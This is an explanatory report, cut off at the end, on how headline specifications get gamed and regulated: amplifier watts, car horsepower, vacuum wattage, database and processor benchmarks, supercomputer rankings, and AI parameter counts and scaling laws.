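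By 2021, FTC staff could find dozens of products that were each advertised with very different power claims. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2022) describes a receiver that some sellers advertised at 45 watts per channel and others at 100. The 45-watt figure was for an 8-ohm load across the full range of human hearing, with 0.08% distortion. The 100-watt figure was for a 6-ohm load and a single 1 kHz tone, with 10% distortion. A competing receiver that delivered 75 watts under the stricter conditions would have looked weaker than the one advertised at 100.

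Audioholics (2024), an audio review site, suggests that the change in 2000 set off the inflated claims. An editorial note in the same article, by the speaker designer Dennis Murphy, instead blames weak enforcement and the growth of multichannel equipment, since advertisers still had to use continuous power. The FTC's explanation was that most buyers can't use technical disclosures even when they have them. The 45-watt receiver supports this explanation. FTC staff found the test conditions on the maker's specification sheet, so a shopper could in principle have looked them up, but she would still have had to convert one figure into the other.

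### The 2024 test and the petition against it

In December 2020 the FTC asked whether to keep the rule, and all but one of the 550 relevant comments supported it. The amended rule took effect on 12 August 2024. Sellers who make a power claim must now state the power the amplifier can deliver into 8 ohms at every frequency from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, with no more than 1% distortion and noise, and label the figure "FTC Power Output Rating." They may add other ratings in less prominent type, with a note that those ratings were not tested under the FTC standard.

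The FTC had first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%. Murphy pointed out that no vacuum-tube amplifier that Stereophile magazine had reviewed in ten years could meet it, although some listeners prefer such amplifiers. The agency raised the limit to 1%.

A single test makes ratings comparable, but it also gives makers one set of conditions to design for. Stereophile's *FTC Updates Amplifier Rule* welcomes the amendments and explains that most amplifiers' ratings will now depend on their performance at 20 kHz, where they are usually weakest. Audioholics objects that music and films demand the least power at that frequency, and that hardly anyone plays a constant tone at full power for five minutes. Some efficient modern amplifiers shut down under those conditions to prevent damage. The site had campaigned in 2020 to save the rule, so it was not objecting to regulation as such.

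The Consumer Technology Association, which represents manufacturers, had opposed the fixed conditions while the FTC was drafting them. The FTC replied that the association had named no company whose products the conditions would harm. On 20 August 2024, eight days after the amendments took effect, the association filed its *Petition for Rule Clarification or, in the Alternative, Amendment*, which asks the FTC to apply the new test only to products designed, tested and made from 12 August onward, and to suspend enforcement in the meantime. An FTC lawyer had told the association that the amendments also covered older products, so makers would have to retest equipment that had left the factory and replace its packaging, which can take four to six months.

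The association makes a stronger argument in its petition about soundbars and powered speakers. Their amplifiers drive built-in loudspeakers, which often have an impedance other than 8 ohms. A rating at 8 ohms would describe a power level that the product can never reach, so the association expects makers to remove all power claims from such products. The amendments allow this because they apply only to sellers who make a power claim, but buyers would then have no figure to compare.

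The FTC asked for public comments in *Petition for Rulemaking of Consumer Technology Association* (2024) and has since moved toward the association's position. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the agency suggests exempting older products and some devices with built-in amplifiers, and concedes that the test works well only for separate amplifiers. Its *Regulatory Agenda*, published in August 2026, still lists the rule as a current rulemaking.

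### Gross and net horsepower

Gross horsepower was American car makers' equivalent of music power. To measure it, they ran an engine on a test stand without its fan, with a free-flowing exhaust and the best possible ignition and fuel settings. They measured net horsepower with the engine set up much as it would be in the car. The gap was small at first. Ate Up With Motor's *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings* gives 92 gross and 85 net for Chevrolet's six-cylinder engine of 1950, and 162 gross and 137 net for its V8 of 1955. Advertised gross figures began to climb in the mid-1950s, when makers saw that horsepower sold cars.

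The Society of Automotive Engineers' *Engine Rating Code* set out the conditions for gross and net horsepower ratings in April 1971. General Motors published both ratings for its 1971 cars. California then required advertisers to use only net figures from 1972, according to Jalopnik's *Gross, Net, Peak, Continuous*. The table gives the horsepower of Chevrolet Chevelle engines, from ChevelleStuff's *1971 Chevelle Engine Horsepower & Torque Specifcations* and *1972 Chevelle Engine Horsepower & Torque Specifications*.

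| Engine (cubic inches) | 1971 gross | 1971 net | 1972 net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, six cylinders | 145 | 110 | 110 |
| 307 V8 | 200 | 140 | 130 |
| 350 V8 (L48) | 270 | 175 | 175 |
| 402 V8 | 300 | 260 | 240 |
| 454 V8 (LS5) | 365 | 285 | 270 |

The 454's advertised horsepower fell from 365 to 270. The new method accounts for 80 of that 95-horsepower drop, and a real reduction in power accounts for the other 15. The 350's advertised horsepower also fell by 95, entirely because of the new method.

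Gross ratings ranked these five engines correctly but misrepresented the gaps between them. The 350 had 90% as much gross horsepower as the 402, but only 67% as much net. Buyers could not have corrected for this with a single conversion factor, because the net ratings were 13% to 35% below the gross ratings.

Engines also lost real power before and after the switch to net ratings. Makers had begun lowering compression so that engines could run on low-lead and unleaded fuel, in preparation for stricter emissions law. According to the car-history site Curbside Classic, Chevrolet's 250 six made 125 net horsepower in 1966, so it had lost 15 real horsepower before the method changed and lost none when it did. Chrysler did not change its gross figures in 1971, although emissions changes had affected its engines too. Its 225-cubic-inch six had 145 gross and 110 net horsepower in 1971, according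 to Carscoops, and was down to 85 net by 1980.

Insurers' surcharges on powerful cars also hurt sales around 1970, but a surcharge changes which engine people order, not how much power it makes. The oil embargo began in October 1973, too late to explain the 1972 figures, though it probably helped keep horsepower out of advertisements for the rest of the decade. Net ratings therefore made horsepower figures more accurate while several other factors were ending the race.

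WardsAuto reported that the engineers' society later revised the net method to remove ambiguous wording that companies could exploit, and added a voluntary "Certified" rating with stricter procedures. Some horsepower figures fell again without any change to the engine. Toyota's V6 Camry, for example, went from 210 horsepower to 190 in the 2006 model year.

### Agreements among car makers

Car makers had tried to restrain the horsepower race themselves. In 1957 Chevrolet was promoting a 283-cubic-inch engine with 283 horsepower, one per cubic inch. That May a car went into the crowd at a stock-car race in Martinsville, Virginia. In June the board of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the US industry's trade body, recommended that its members stop racing and stop supporting racers. It also asked them not to advertise speed or mention horsepower in any context that suggested speed.

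The companies closed their official racing programs, but several went on selling high-performance parts, often as police or heavy-duty equipment. The resolution did not stop them from building more powerful engines or listing the horsepower in brochures. By 1962 Chevrolet offered a 409-cubic-inch engine rated at 409 horsepower. That June Henry Ford II withdrew Ford from the resolution, saying that it no longer had any purpose or effect, and Chrysler soon followed.

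General Motors, by contrast, ordered its divisions out of racing in early 1963. According to Jalopnik, it also had an internal limit of one gross horsepower per 10 pounds of a car's weight, with an exception for the Corvette. A 3,500-pound car could therefore have no more than 350 advertised horsepower. The limit gave engineers a reason to understate an engine's power, as did drag racing, which often sorted cars into classes by advertised horsepower.

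Japanese carmakers settled on a ceiling for listed horsepower of 280 metric, or 276 in American units. Nissan reached it in 1989 with the Fairlady Z and the Skyline GT-R. Annual road deaths in Japan had passed 10,000 the year before, and the transport ministry, which approved new models, wanted restraint. The ceiling was never a law, but for about 15 years no Japanese maker listed a car for the home market above it.

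Carmakers kept to the ceiling much more closely in their printed ratings than in their engines. Nissan rated three generations of the Skyline GT-R at 280 horsepower, while their torque, or turning force, rose from 353 to 392 newton-meters. Owners who put the last generation on a test stand generally measured more than 300 horsepower. Toyota rated the 1993 Supra at 280 horsepower in Japan and 320 in the United States, where it had different turbochargers and fuel injectors. A Japanese buyer in the 1990s saw the same horsepower figure on every fast car and had to compare them by torque, road tests or reputation.

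Japan's car industry association ended its horsepower limit in 2004. Road deaths had fallen to about 7,400 a year even though cars had not become less powerful, which weakened the safety argument for the limit, and imported cars had never been subject to it. Honda released a 300-horsepower Legend that October.

In the earlier example of two rival firms, each gains sales by raising its number whatever the other does, so an agreement to hold back should collapse unless someone can detect and punish cheating. The American resolution depended on judging whether an advertisement suggested speed, and no outside body enforced it. Japan's makers could easily check each other's published figures, and a ministry they all dealt with supported the limit. These differences probably explain why the American resolution lasted five years and the Japanese limit 15. But the Japanese limit covered only the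 figures that makers published.

Such agreements are also legally risky, because competitors who promise not to compete may harm their customers. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the same American association, alleging that its members had conspired to delay pollution-control equipment.

### A cap on vacuum-cleaner watts

European makers advertised vacuum cleaners by motor power, some at more than 2,000 watts. How much dust a cleaner removes from a carpet also depends on the motor's efficiency, the design of the cleaning head and the seals. A maker could therefore fit a motor that used more electricity, raising the advertised wattage and the buyer's electricity bill without necessarily removing more dust.

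The European Union capped vacuum-cleaner wattage in Commission Regulation 666/2013 and set minimum standards for cleaning, so that makers couldn't comply simply by selling weaker machines.

| Requirement | From 1 September 2014 | From 1 September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power | under 1,600 W | under 900 W |
| Calculated electricity use per year | under 62 kWh | under 43 kWh |
| Dust pick-up on carpet | at least 70% | at least 75% |
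| Dust pick-up on hard floor | at least 95% | at least 98% |
| Dust blown back into the room | no limit | at most 1% |
| Noise | no limit | at most 80 dB |

The formula for yearly electricity use also gave a higher figure to machines that left more dust behind, on the assumption that their owners would go over the floor again.

Many buyers still trusted watts. British shops reported a rush for powerful models before the first deadline. The consumer group Which? had warned that five of the seven cleaners it had named Best Buys since January 2013 had motors above 1,600 watts. This suggests that the best cleaners of the time tended to be powerful, but it doesn't show that they needed the power, because makers had little reason to build an excellent low-watt cleaner while buyers were choosing by watts.

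The cap ended the wattage race, because makers could no longer use 2,000 watts to sell a new model. Its effect on cleaning is harder to isolate, because the power limit and the pick-up standards took effect on the same days and makers redesigned motors and cleaning heads to meet both. The minimum standards rose while permitted power fell by 44%, so the law at least did not sacrifice cleaning performance to save power. The 75% pick-up minimum is still well below what a good machine achieves, however, and cordless cleaners, which the regulation didn't cover, were gaining market share in the same years.

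### The label and the empty container

A companion measure, Regulation 665/2013, required every cleaner to carry an energy label from September 2014, with a grade from A to G and separate grades for carpets, hard floors and dust in the exhaust. Laboratories measured all of this with an empty dust container, but in many machines the airflow drops as the container or bag fills.

Dyson, the British maker of bagless vacuum cleaners, asked the EU's General Court to annul the label regulation but did not challenge the power cap. Dyson had a commercial interest because it sold its cleaners on the claim that they did not lose suction. The court rejected the case in 2015, accepting that nobody had shown tests with a full container to be repeatable. On appeal in May 2017, the Court of Justice set aside most of that judgment. It ruled that the Commission had to choose a test method as close as possible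 to real conditions, because the directive behind the label required information about energy consumed during use.

The General Court then annulled the whole label regulation on 8 November 2018, because it could not separate the test method from the rest. The Commission did not appeal, and the label disappeared in January 2019.

In 2015 Dyson accused its German rival BSH, the maker of Bosch and Siemens cleaners, of benefiting from tests with an empty container. It alleged that some models rated at 750 watts used sensors to draw more than 1,600 watts as they filled with dust. BSH denied any wrongdoing and said that the sensors kept the suction steady. If Dyson's measurements were right, a machine could meet the cap in the laboratory and exceed it at home, much as Japanese sports cars were advertised at 280 horsepower but produced more.

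American critics thought the FTC's amplifier test was too harsh to resemble home use, while Dyson thought the Commission's vacuum-cleaner test was too gentle. Regulators prefer simple laboratory conditions because different laboratories have to get the same result, and a steady tone or an empty bag is easy to reproduce. The General Court held that ease of reproduction was not enough to justify the label. The 900-watt cap stayed in force, but European shoppers lost the official grades for comparing the machines that met it.

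## Computer speed tests with shared rules and audits

Regulators wrote the rules for amplifiers and vacuum cleaners, but computer makers began writing their own in the late 1980s. By then, so many speed claims were unreliable that even honest sellers gained little from making them. The bodies these companies founded are the closest precedent for AI leaderboards, because in both cases a fixed set of tasks produces the score, sellers often run the test themselves, and their engineers can study the tasks in advance.

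### Why rivals accepted a referee

In the 1980s banks and shops began to record each withdrawal or sale as it happened, and makers of computers and databases competed on how many of these transactions their systems could handle per second. From the mid-1980s many quoted scores from TP1, a test developed at IBM that imitated cash-machine withdrawals. TP1 left out the network and the pauses while customers think, which inflated the scores, and nobody supervised how companies ran it.

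Jim Gray, a database engineer, and 24 others proposed a better test, DebitCredit, in the trade magazine Datamation on 1 April 1985. It restored the network and the users, and required 95% of transactions to finish in under a second. Companies also had to publish the cost of the whole system, including five years of maintenance. Shanley recalls in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (1998) that companies adopted the name DebitCredit but often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down.

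On 10 August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Shanley, who became its chief operating officer, writes that sellers felt their competitors' claims were ruining everyone's credibility. That gave rivals a reason to cooperate. In Grossman's argument, a seller reveals the true number of apples in a box because buyers can check it. Database buyers couldn't check a TP1 score, so a company with a fast system had little way to prove how fast it was.

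### The council's rules

The council published its first test, TPC-A, in November 1989. The specification required each company to release its test data in a full disclosure report, and it included checks to stop companies from reporting a peak speed that the system couldn't sustain, much as the FTC had done with "music" power. Gray had already introduced the disclosure report and the independent audit in an earlier benchmark, according to a TPC tribute to him.

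Companies had to report price as well as speed. The first TPC-A result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second (tps) at $25,500 per tps, and the highest ever was 3,692 tps at $4,873 per tps. These figures imply system prices of about $840,000 and $18 million, so the record system was 112 times as fast for about 21 times the price. Shanley doubts that ordinary systems improved as much. He explains that the first entrants had hardly tuned their systems, and that companies later learned from each other how best to run the test.

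A published price also needs rules. TPC's *Oracle SPARC SuperCluster with T3-4s* reports 30.2 million transactions per minute on a later test, TPC-C, at a three-year cost of $30.5 million, or $1.01 for each transaction per minute. Components and maintenance came to $60.9 million before a $30.4 million discount. The council bans individually negotiated discounts, so in principle any customer making the same purchase could have got the same price.

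Disclosure reports soon led rivals to complain, and the council had no procedure for judging their complaints. During 1990 and 1991 it gave that job to its Technical Advisory Board, which investigates challenges and recommends a decision to the full membership. If members vote that a result seriously breaks the rules, the council removes it. Buyers who doubted the Pentium 4's benchmark scores, by contrast, had to sue Intel.

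The hardest early case came in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied, with some justification in Shanley's view, that it had followed the rules as written. The council never ruled on the accusation, but that September it banned "benchmark specials," meaning any feature whose main purpose is to raise scores and which has no corresponding use in real applications. Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994 rather than test the option against the new rule.

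The council also began certifying auditors in 1993. An auditor has to approve each result before the company submits or advertises it, because removing a false result later doesn't undo the harm to competitors.

The TPC adopted separate rules for advertising in June 1991. According to its *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009), Oracle advertised in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that its software on Sun computers was faster than an IBM system with a published score. Oracle had no published result to support this and promised one for 14 October. IBM complained, according to iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*, and the council fined Oracle US$10,000.

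That November, Oracle and Sun reported an audited 7.6 million transactions per minute on a system priced at $18.1 million. The fine was about 0.05% of that price, so the amount alone can't have deterred anyone. The publicity may have mattered more. The council had fined companies before, but eWEEK's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* reports that this was the first time it had announced a fine.

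### How vendors defeated the decision-support test

TPC-D tested a different kind of work, answering a manager's complicated questions about years of sales from a database. It had 17 fixed queries and two steps that updated the data. Shanley's history dates the test's approval to April 1994, but another TPC page says April 1995, which fits better with a first result in December 1995.

In November 1998 Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, offered $1 million to anyone who could make Microsoft's database run one of these queries at 1% of Oracle's speed. Oracle had run Query 5 on a terabyte of data in 71 seconds. The following January IBM ran it in less than a second on a cheaper system, according to ESJ's *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (1999).

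IBM's database had recently gained a feature called materialized views, which let an administrator compute and store answers to expected questions in advance. Oracle added the feature too. The table compares two audited TPC-D results on the same line of Sun server, from TPC's *Sun Starfire Ultra Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8* (1998) and TPC's *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999).

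| | April 1998 | February 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 64 at 336 MHz | 64 at 400 MHz |
| Query 5 | 1,315.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| All 17 queries, one after another | 11,708 seconds | 1,601 seconds |
| Power score | 8,870.6 | 121,824.7 |
| Time to load the database | 27 hours | 47 hours |
| Disk space, relative to the data | 5.6 times | 9.8 times |
| Five-year price | $8.5 million | $10.2 million |

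The processors' clock speed rose 19%, while the power score rose almost 14-fold. New disks probably contributed, but the longer loading time and extra disk space suggest that most of the gain came from doing more of the work before timing began.

The scoring formula magnified the effect. The power score depends on the geometric mean of 19 times, one for each query and update, so halving the time of a one-second query raises the score as much as halving the time of a one-hour query. Query 5's improvement alone raised the score by nearly 50%. The total time for all 17 queries fell only about sevenfold. An earlier TPC file, dated 22 January, gives a score of 70,343.7 for the same number of processors at the same speed, so three more weeks of work raised the score by 73%.

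The same auditor, Francois Raab, signed both results in the table. Neither result broke a rule, and materialized views were a product feature that customers could use. ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999) quotes an analyst, Mike Schiff, who called them a great thing for people who know their questions in advance and no help to people who don't. TPC-D was meant to represent people who don't, but its queries were public, so every company taking the test knew the questions in advance. Contamination causes a similar problem in AI benchmarks.

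The council dropped TPC-D in April 1999 and replaced it with two tests on the same database. TPC-H, which bans stored answers, represents users asking new questions, while TPC-R allowed stored answers and represented routine reports. Shanley (1999) defends TPC-D in *TPC Benchmark Status*, arguing that it had pushed companies to cut the time customers wait for answers.

The council was set up to stop misleading speed claims, but it found that it had to supply a headline number. It also merged TPC-D's two speed scores, one for a single user and one for several users at once, because having two had confused the market. Shanley explains that "both vendors and users alike want one primary performance number."

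The split only partly worked. Nambiar and Poess, who worked for Hewlett-Packard and Oracle, wrote in *The Making of TPC-DS* that TPC-R attracted so little interest that the council ended it in January 2006. TPC-H survived, but its queries were also public, and they conceded that engineers could still tune their systems to those queries. Their proposed successor, TPC-DS, had 99 queries with details that changed randomly.

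### SPEC and the compilers

In 1988, workstation makers founded SPEC, whose tests supplied the Pentium 4 scores mentioned earlier. Its first processor suite, from 1989, timed ten programs and combined the results in a geometric mean. One program, matrix300, did little except multiply 300-by-300 grids of numbers and spent 99% of its time on a single line of code.

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* recounts how a new IBM compiler sped up matrix300, a test program that did little except multiply large grids of numbers. The compiler rearranged the multiplication to work on small blocks of numbers, which the processor could keep in its fast cache, and matrix300 ran nine times faster on the same computer. The overall score was a geometric mean of ten programs' results, so this change alone would raise it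 by about 25%. The technique is legitimate and helps other programs that multiply large grids, but few buyers had software that did almost nothing else. SPEC left matrix300 out of its 1992 suite.

Another compiler problem arose in 2024. Intel's compiler had produced faster code for xalancbmk, a program in SPEC's 2017 processor suite that converts documents from one format to another. In a notice later added to existing results, including SPEC (2023), the organization said that the compiler used advance knowledge of SPEC's code and data to make a change of "narrow applicability," and that it would publish no more results that relied on the change.

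ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, found more than 2,000 such notices and a day later raised its count to more than 2,500. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* gives more than 2,600. "Invalidates" is a little strong, since SPEC left the old results in its database for historical reference. Xalancbmk is one of ten programs in the integer suite, so a compiler that doubled the program's speed would raise the overall score by 7%. That is far less than the gain matrix300 allowed, but enough to matter when comparing servers with similar scores.

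Many of the flagged results belonged to companies such as Dell, which had tested their servers with an Intel compiler. A buyer comparing two servers was therefore partly comparing compilers. Differences between harnesses can similarly distort comparisons of AI models.

### Supercomputers and a single equation

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It uses one test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), which measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. The score is in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of arithmetic operations per second.

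A machine's HPL score depends far more on how fast it does arithmetic than on how fast it moves data. If the number of equations doubles, the arithmetic grows eightfold but the data the machine must move grows only fourfold, so on a large enough problem a slow memory hardly affects the score. In the High Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG), most of the numbers in the equations are zero, and the machine spends much of its time fetching the others from memory. Many scientific programs also spend much of their time this way. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists scores on both tests.

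| Machine | HPL rank | HPL, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2,198.4 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2 | 1,809.0 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 9 | 442.0 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 21 | 135.4 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

LineShine, which still led the list in November 2026, is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 37% faster on HPCG. These figures are close to the two extremes, and the speedup on a scientist's own program will usually fall somewhere between them.

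Jack Dongarra, who created the Linpack benchmark, has criticized it openly. In *Confessions of an Accidental Benchmarker*, a set of conference slides, Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux recall that in the early 1990s High-Performance Linpack (HPL) ranked machines much as full scientific programs would. They believed that this correlation had since weakened and that HPL "skews system design." The criticism supported their proposal at the time for a second ranking, HPCG, though Dongarra was also criticizing his own work.

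William Kramer, deputy director of the Blue Waters supercomputer project in Illinois, estimated in *Top problems with the TOP500* (Kramer, 2012) that Blue Waters could have had three to four times the peak speed for the same money. It would have needed graphics processors throughout, very little memory and extremely small storage, which would have made it hard for many scientists to use. His center refused to enter the TOP500 list. He was defending that decision, but his estimate shows how strong the temptation was to give up usefulness for peak speed. He also claimed, without naming them, that other centers had given in to it.

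*An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) covers the lists from 1993 to 2018. Among machines that reached the top five from 2009 onward, BlueGene/L had the most memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic speed, at 1.2 bytes per operation in 2009. Summit, the leader in 2018, had 0.13. Sim and colleagues write that computing centers find it easier to argue for more arithmetic speed than for anything else.

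Sim and colleagues also link that ninefold fall to limits on modern processors' memory bandwidth, so the list can't account for all of it. Similar limits had left the Pentium 4 waiting for data. The list probably pushed some centers further in the direction hardware was already taking. Its influence is easiest to believe where a rank has political value. Experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine's first place might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency in computing more than its standing in AI.

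TOP500 now publishes HPCG scores but still ranks by HPL. JUPITER Booster, a leading European machine, had no submitted HPCG result by June 2026. A second score puts little pressure on contestants if they can choose not to submit it.

### Phones and graphics chips that recognized the test

No organization comparable to the TPC governed the apps that reviewers used to test phones. In July 2013 AnandTech followed up on a forum post about Samsung's Galaxy S4 and found that the graphics chip ran at 533 MHz in certain benchmark apps but at no more than 480 MHz in games. The phone's software recognized the benchmarks by name. That October AnandTech reported that every phone maker it worked with, except Apple and Motorola, had shipped at least one device that raised its processor speed for benchmarks. It estimated the gain at up to 5% in processor tests and less than 10% in graphics tests.

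Ars Technica measured a larger effect on Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 by running a benchmark under a different name, so that the phone wouldn't recognize it. Recognizing the benchmark had raised the phone's scores by up to 20%, a gain that buyers didn't get in everyday use.

A similar dispute had arisen over graphics chips a decade earlier. In May 2003, after the website ExtremeTech reported problems with Nvidia's software, the benchmark company Futuremark changed its 3DMark03 test so that the software could no longer recognize it. The score of Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell by 24.1%, compared with 1.9% for a card from its rival ATI. Futuremark called the practice cheating, but within two weeks it withdrew the word in a joint statement with Nvidia. Futuremark owned the test but depended on the chip industry for support, and it had no membership rules that would have let rivals decide the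 case.

Intel's compiler also recognized a test, even under SPEC's rules, so a governing body doesn't always prevent such attempts. But the record was easier to correct than it was for phones, because SPEC's results include the compiler each company used. SPEC could therefore mark more than 2,600 of them, which nobody could do for old phone reviews.

### What the audits caught and what they cost

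Audits worked best against claims that anyone could check against a written rule. After 1993 a company could no longer skip the slow parts of a TPC test and still publish an official score. If it advertised a score it didn't have, a rival could complain and get a ruling.

Audits were much less effective against tuning. An auditor could confirm that a computer had answered Query 5 in 0.7 seconds, but the council's members had to vote to change the test if that speed meant nothing to customers. TPC-D lasted a little over three years from its first result, and matrix300 lasted about as long. Shanley considers this normal, because companies fix the easy problems that a new test uncovers and then have only the difficult ones left. A test that improves products for three years before it stops being useful has done buyers some good, provided somebody replaces it promptly. Replacement required the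 support of two-thirds of the members, which were the companies being tested.

Shanley writes that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, running TPC tests. TPC-D had only 28 official results by early 1998, compared with 143 for the older and cheaper TPC-C. Supercomputer benchmarks also use up machine time. One HPL run on IBM's Sequoia took 23 hours and used about $8,600 of electricity, according to Dongarra and colleagues, and the lost day of research was probably worth much more.

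A test that costs this much favors large companies, and smaller sellers may go without a score. The council had 40 to 45 members in the 1990s and only 25 in 2008, though mergers among computer makers may explain much of the decline. Those 25 companies and a few outsiders published about 55 results a year. Audits of AI scores would have to be faster, because a lab may release several models in the time a database company took to prepare one audited result.

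## What AI release records show about parameter counts and context windows

A parameter count is easier to check than a database's speed. A lab knows the exact total for its own models, and anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Until 2023 the leading labs usually published the total, and it rose fast. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In August 2021 AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, with 178 billion. That October Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion and called it the world's largest and most powerful generative language model. DeepMind's Gopher followed in December with 280 billion, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in April 2022.

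Jurassic-1 had 1.7% more parameters than GPT-3, and PaLM had 1.9% more than the Microsoft and Nvidia model. No user would notice a margin that small, so these look like headline-number competition. But most of the big models weren't for sale, and outsiders couldn't use Gopher or PaLM when their makers announced them, so the count mainly impressed other researchers, investors and possible recruits. Labs also had a scientific reason to want more parameters.

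### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, gave that reason in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Given enough text, the loss fell smoothly as models grew, by about 5% with each doubling of the parameter count.

A lab also has to decide how to spend a fixed amount of computing. The number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

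compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. For the same money, a lab can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computing should go into size. A lab with ten times the computing should make its model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

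Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, corrected this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the computing, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Their method differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues partly in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which labs usually lower during a run. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule for lowering it to the length of each run, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models.

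The best balance was about 20 tokens of text per parameter. To test this ratio, DeepMind trained a model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same amount of computing it had used for Gopher. The table's last column shows how large each model would have been if its maker had used the same computing at this ratio. Compute then equals 120 × parameters², so the number of parameters is √(compute ÷ 120).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Compute (10²³ operations) | Size at 20 tokens per parameter (billions) |
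|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 | 51 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 5.0 | 65 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 8.6 | 85 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 25 | 145 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 | 70 |

Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did better than GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so each answer took less computing. By DeepMind's rule, the four earlier models were three to six times too large for the amount of computing used to train them.

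### Advertising or a mistaken theory

Intel had made a similar engineering bet with its deeper pipelines, which careful calculation supported and which would also raise the advertised number. In both cases, engineers honestly believed in a change that also produced a number buyers liked, so it is hard to say whether the engineers' beliefs or the number's appeal drove the race.

Some labs increased parameter counts by more than scaling theory implied they should. The Microsoft and Nvidia model used about 2.7 times as much computing as GPT-3. Under Kaplan's rule, that increase would have meant doubling the parameter count and training on about 30% more text. Instead, the companies tripled the parameter count and used 10% less text. They needn't have done this for marketing, since clean text was hard to gather and GPT-3 may have been smaller than the rule implied it should be. But a lab that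 wanted to announce the world's largest model would have made the same choice.

Labs' behavior after the correction is evidence against advertising as the main cause. DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a quarter the size of its own Gopher, as the better model. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly the same as Chinchilla. Intel, by contrast, lengthened its pipeline to 31 stages two years after IBM's engineers published their warning about power. A mistaken theory probably explains most of the parameter race, though labs also benefited from the publicity.

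### Silence and smaller models

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for withholding the model's size. Under Grossman's argument about the box of apples, a seller with a high number will reveal it. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. If so, OpenAI withheld a number that would have made an excellent headline.

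Withholding parameter counts became more convenient for AI labs once their models shrank. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the size of closed models from how fast they produce text and what they cost to use. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports estimates of about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with a model about a ninth of its size, and could hardly have used the parameter count to advertise it.

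These estimates are rough and now old. The reported 1.8 trillion may also count all of a model's parameters, while estimates based on speed and price mostly reflect the parameters it uses for each token, which can be a small part of the total. The true drop could therefore be smaller than nine to one.

Epoch attributes the shrinkage partly to higher demand than expected, which meant companies needed models that were cheap to run. They had also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation, and the Chinchilla result gave them reason to devote more of their computing to text. These causes have little to do with buyers comparing sizes. Epoch expected GPT-5 and Claude 4 to match or slightly exceed the original GPT-4 in size, but outsiders can't confirm this unless the labs disclose the figures.

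### Total and active parameters

Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, so its maker can't hide the total. These totals are still high. *Cascadia* (2026) describes running Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on eleven linked personal computers. But they aren't directly comparable to GPT-3's total, because GPT-3 used all its parameters for every token and many newer models use only some of theirs.

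Inkling is a mixture of experts, a model made of many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of parameters active at once largely determines how much computing each token takes. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick have 109 billion and 400 billion parameters, as the programmer Simon Willison noted when they came out, but both use 17 billion for each token. A seller can therefore quote either number, much as an amplifier maker could quote the watts for one channel or the total for all channels.

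Neither parameter count nor context window size is a good guide to quality. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on questions about sets of invented documents. The table gives the share of correct answers for six of them at two input lengths.

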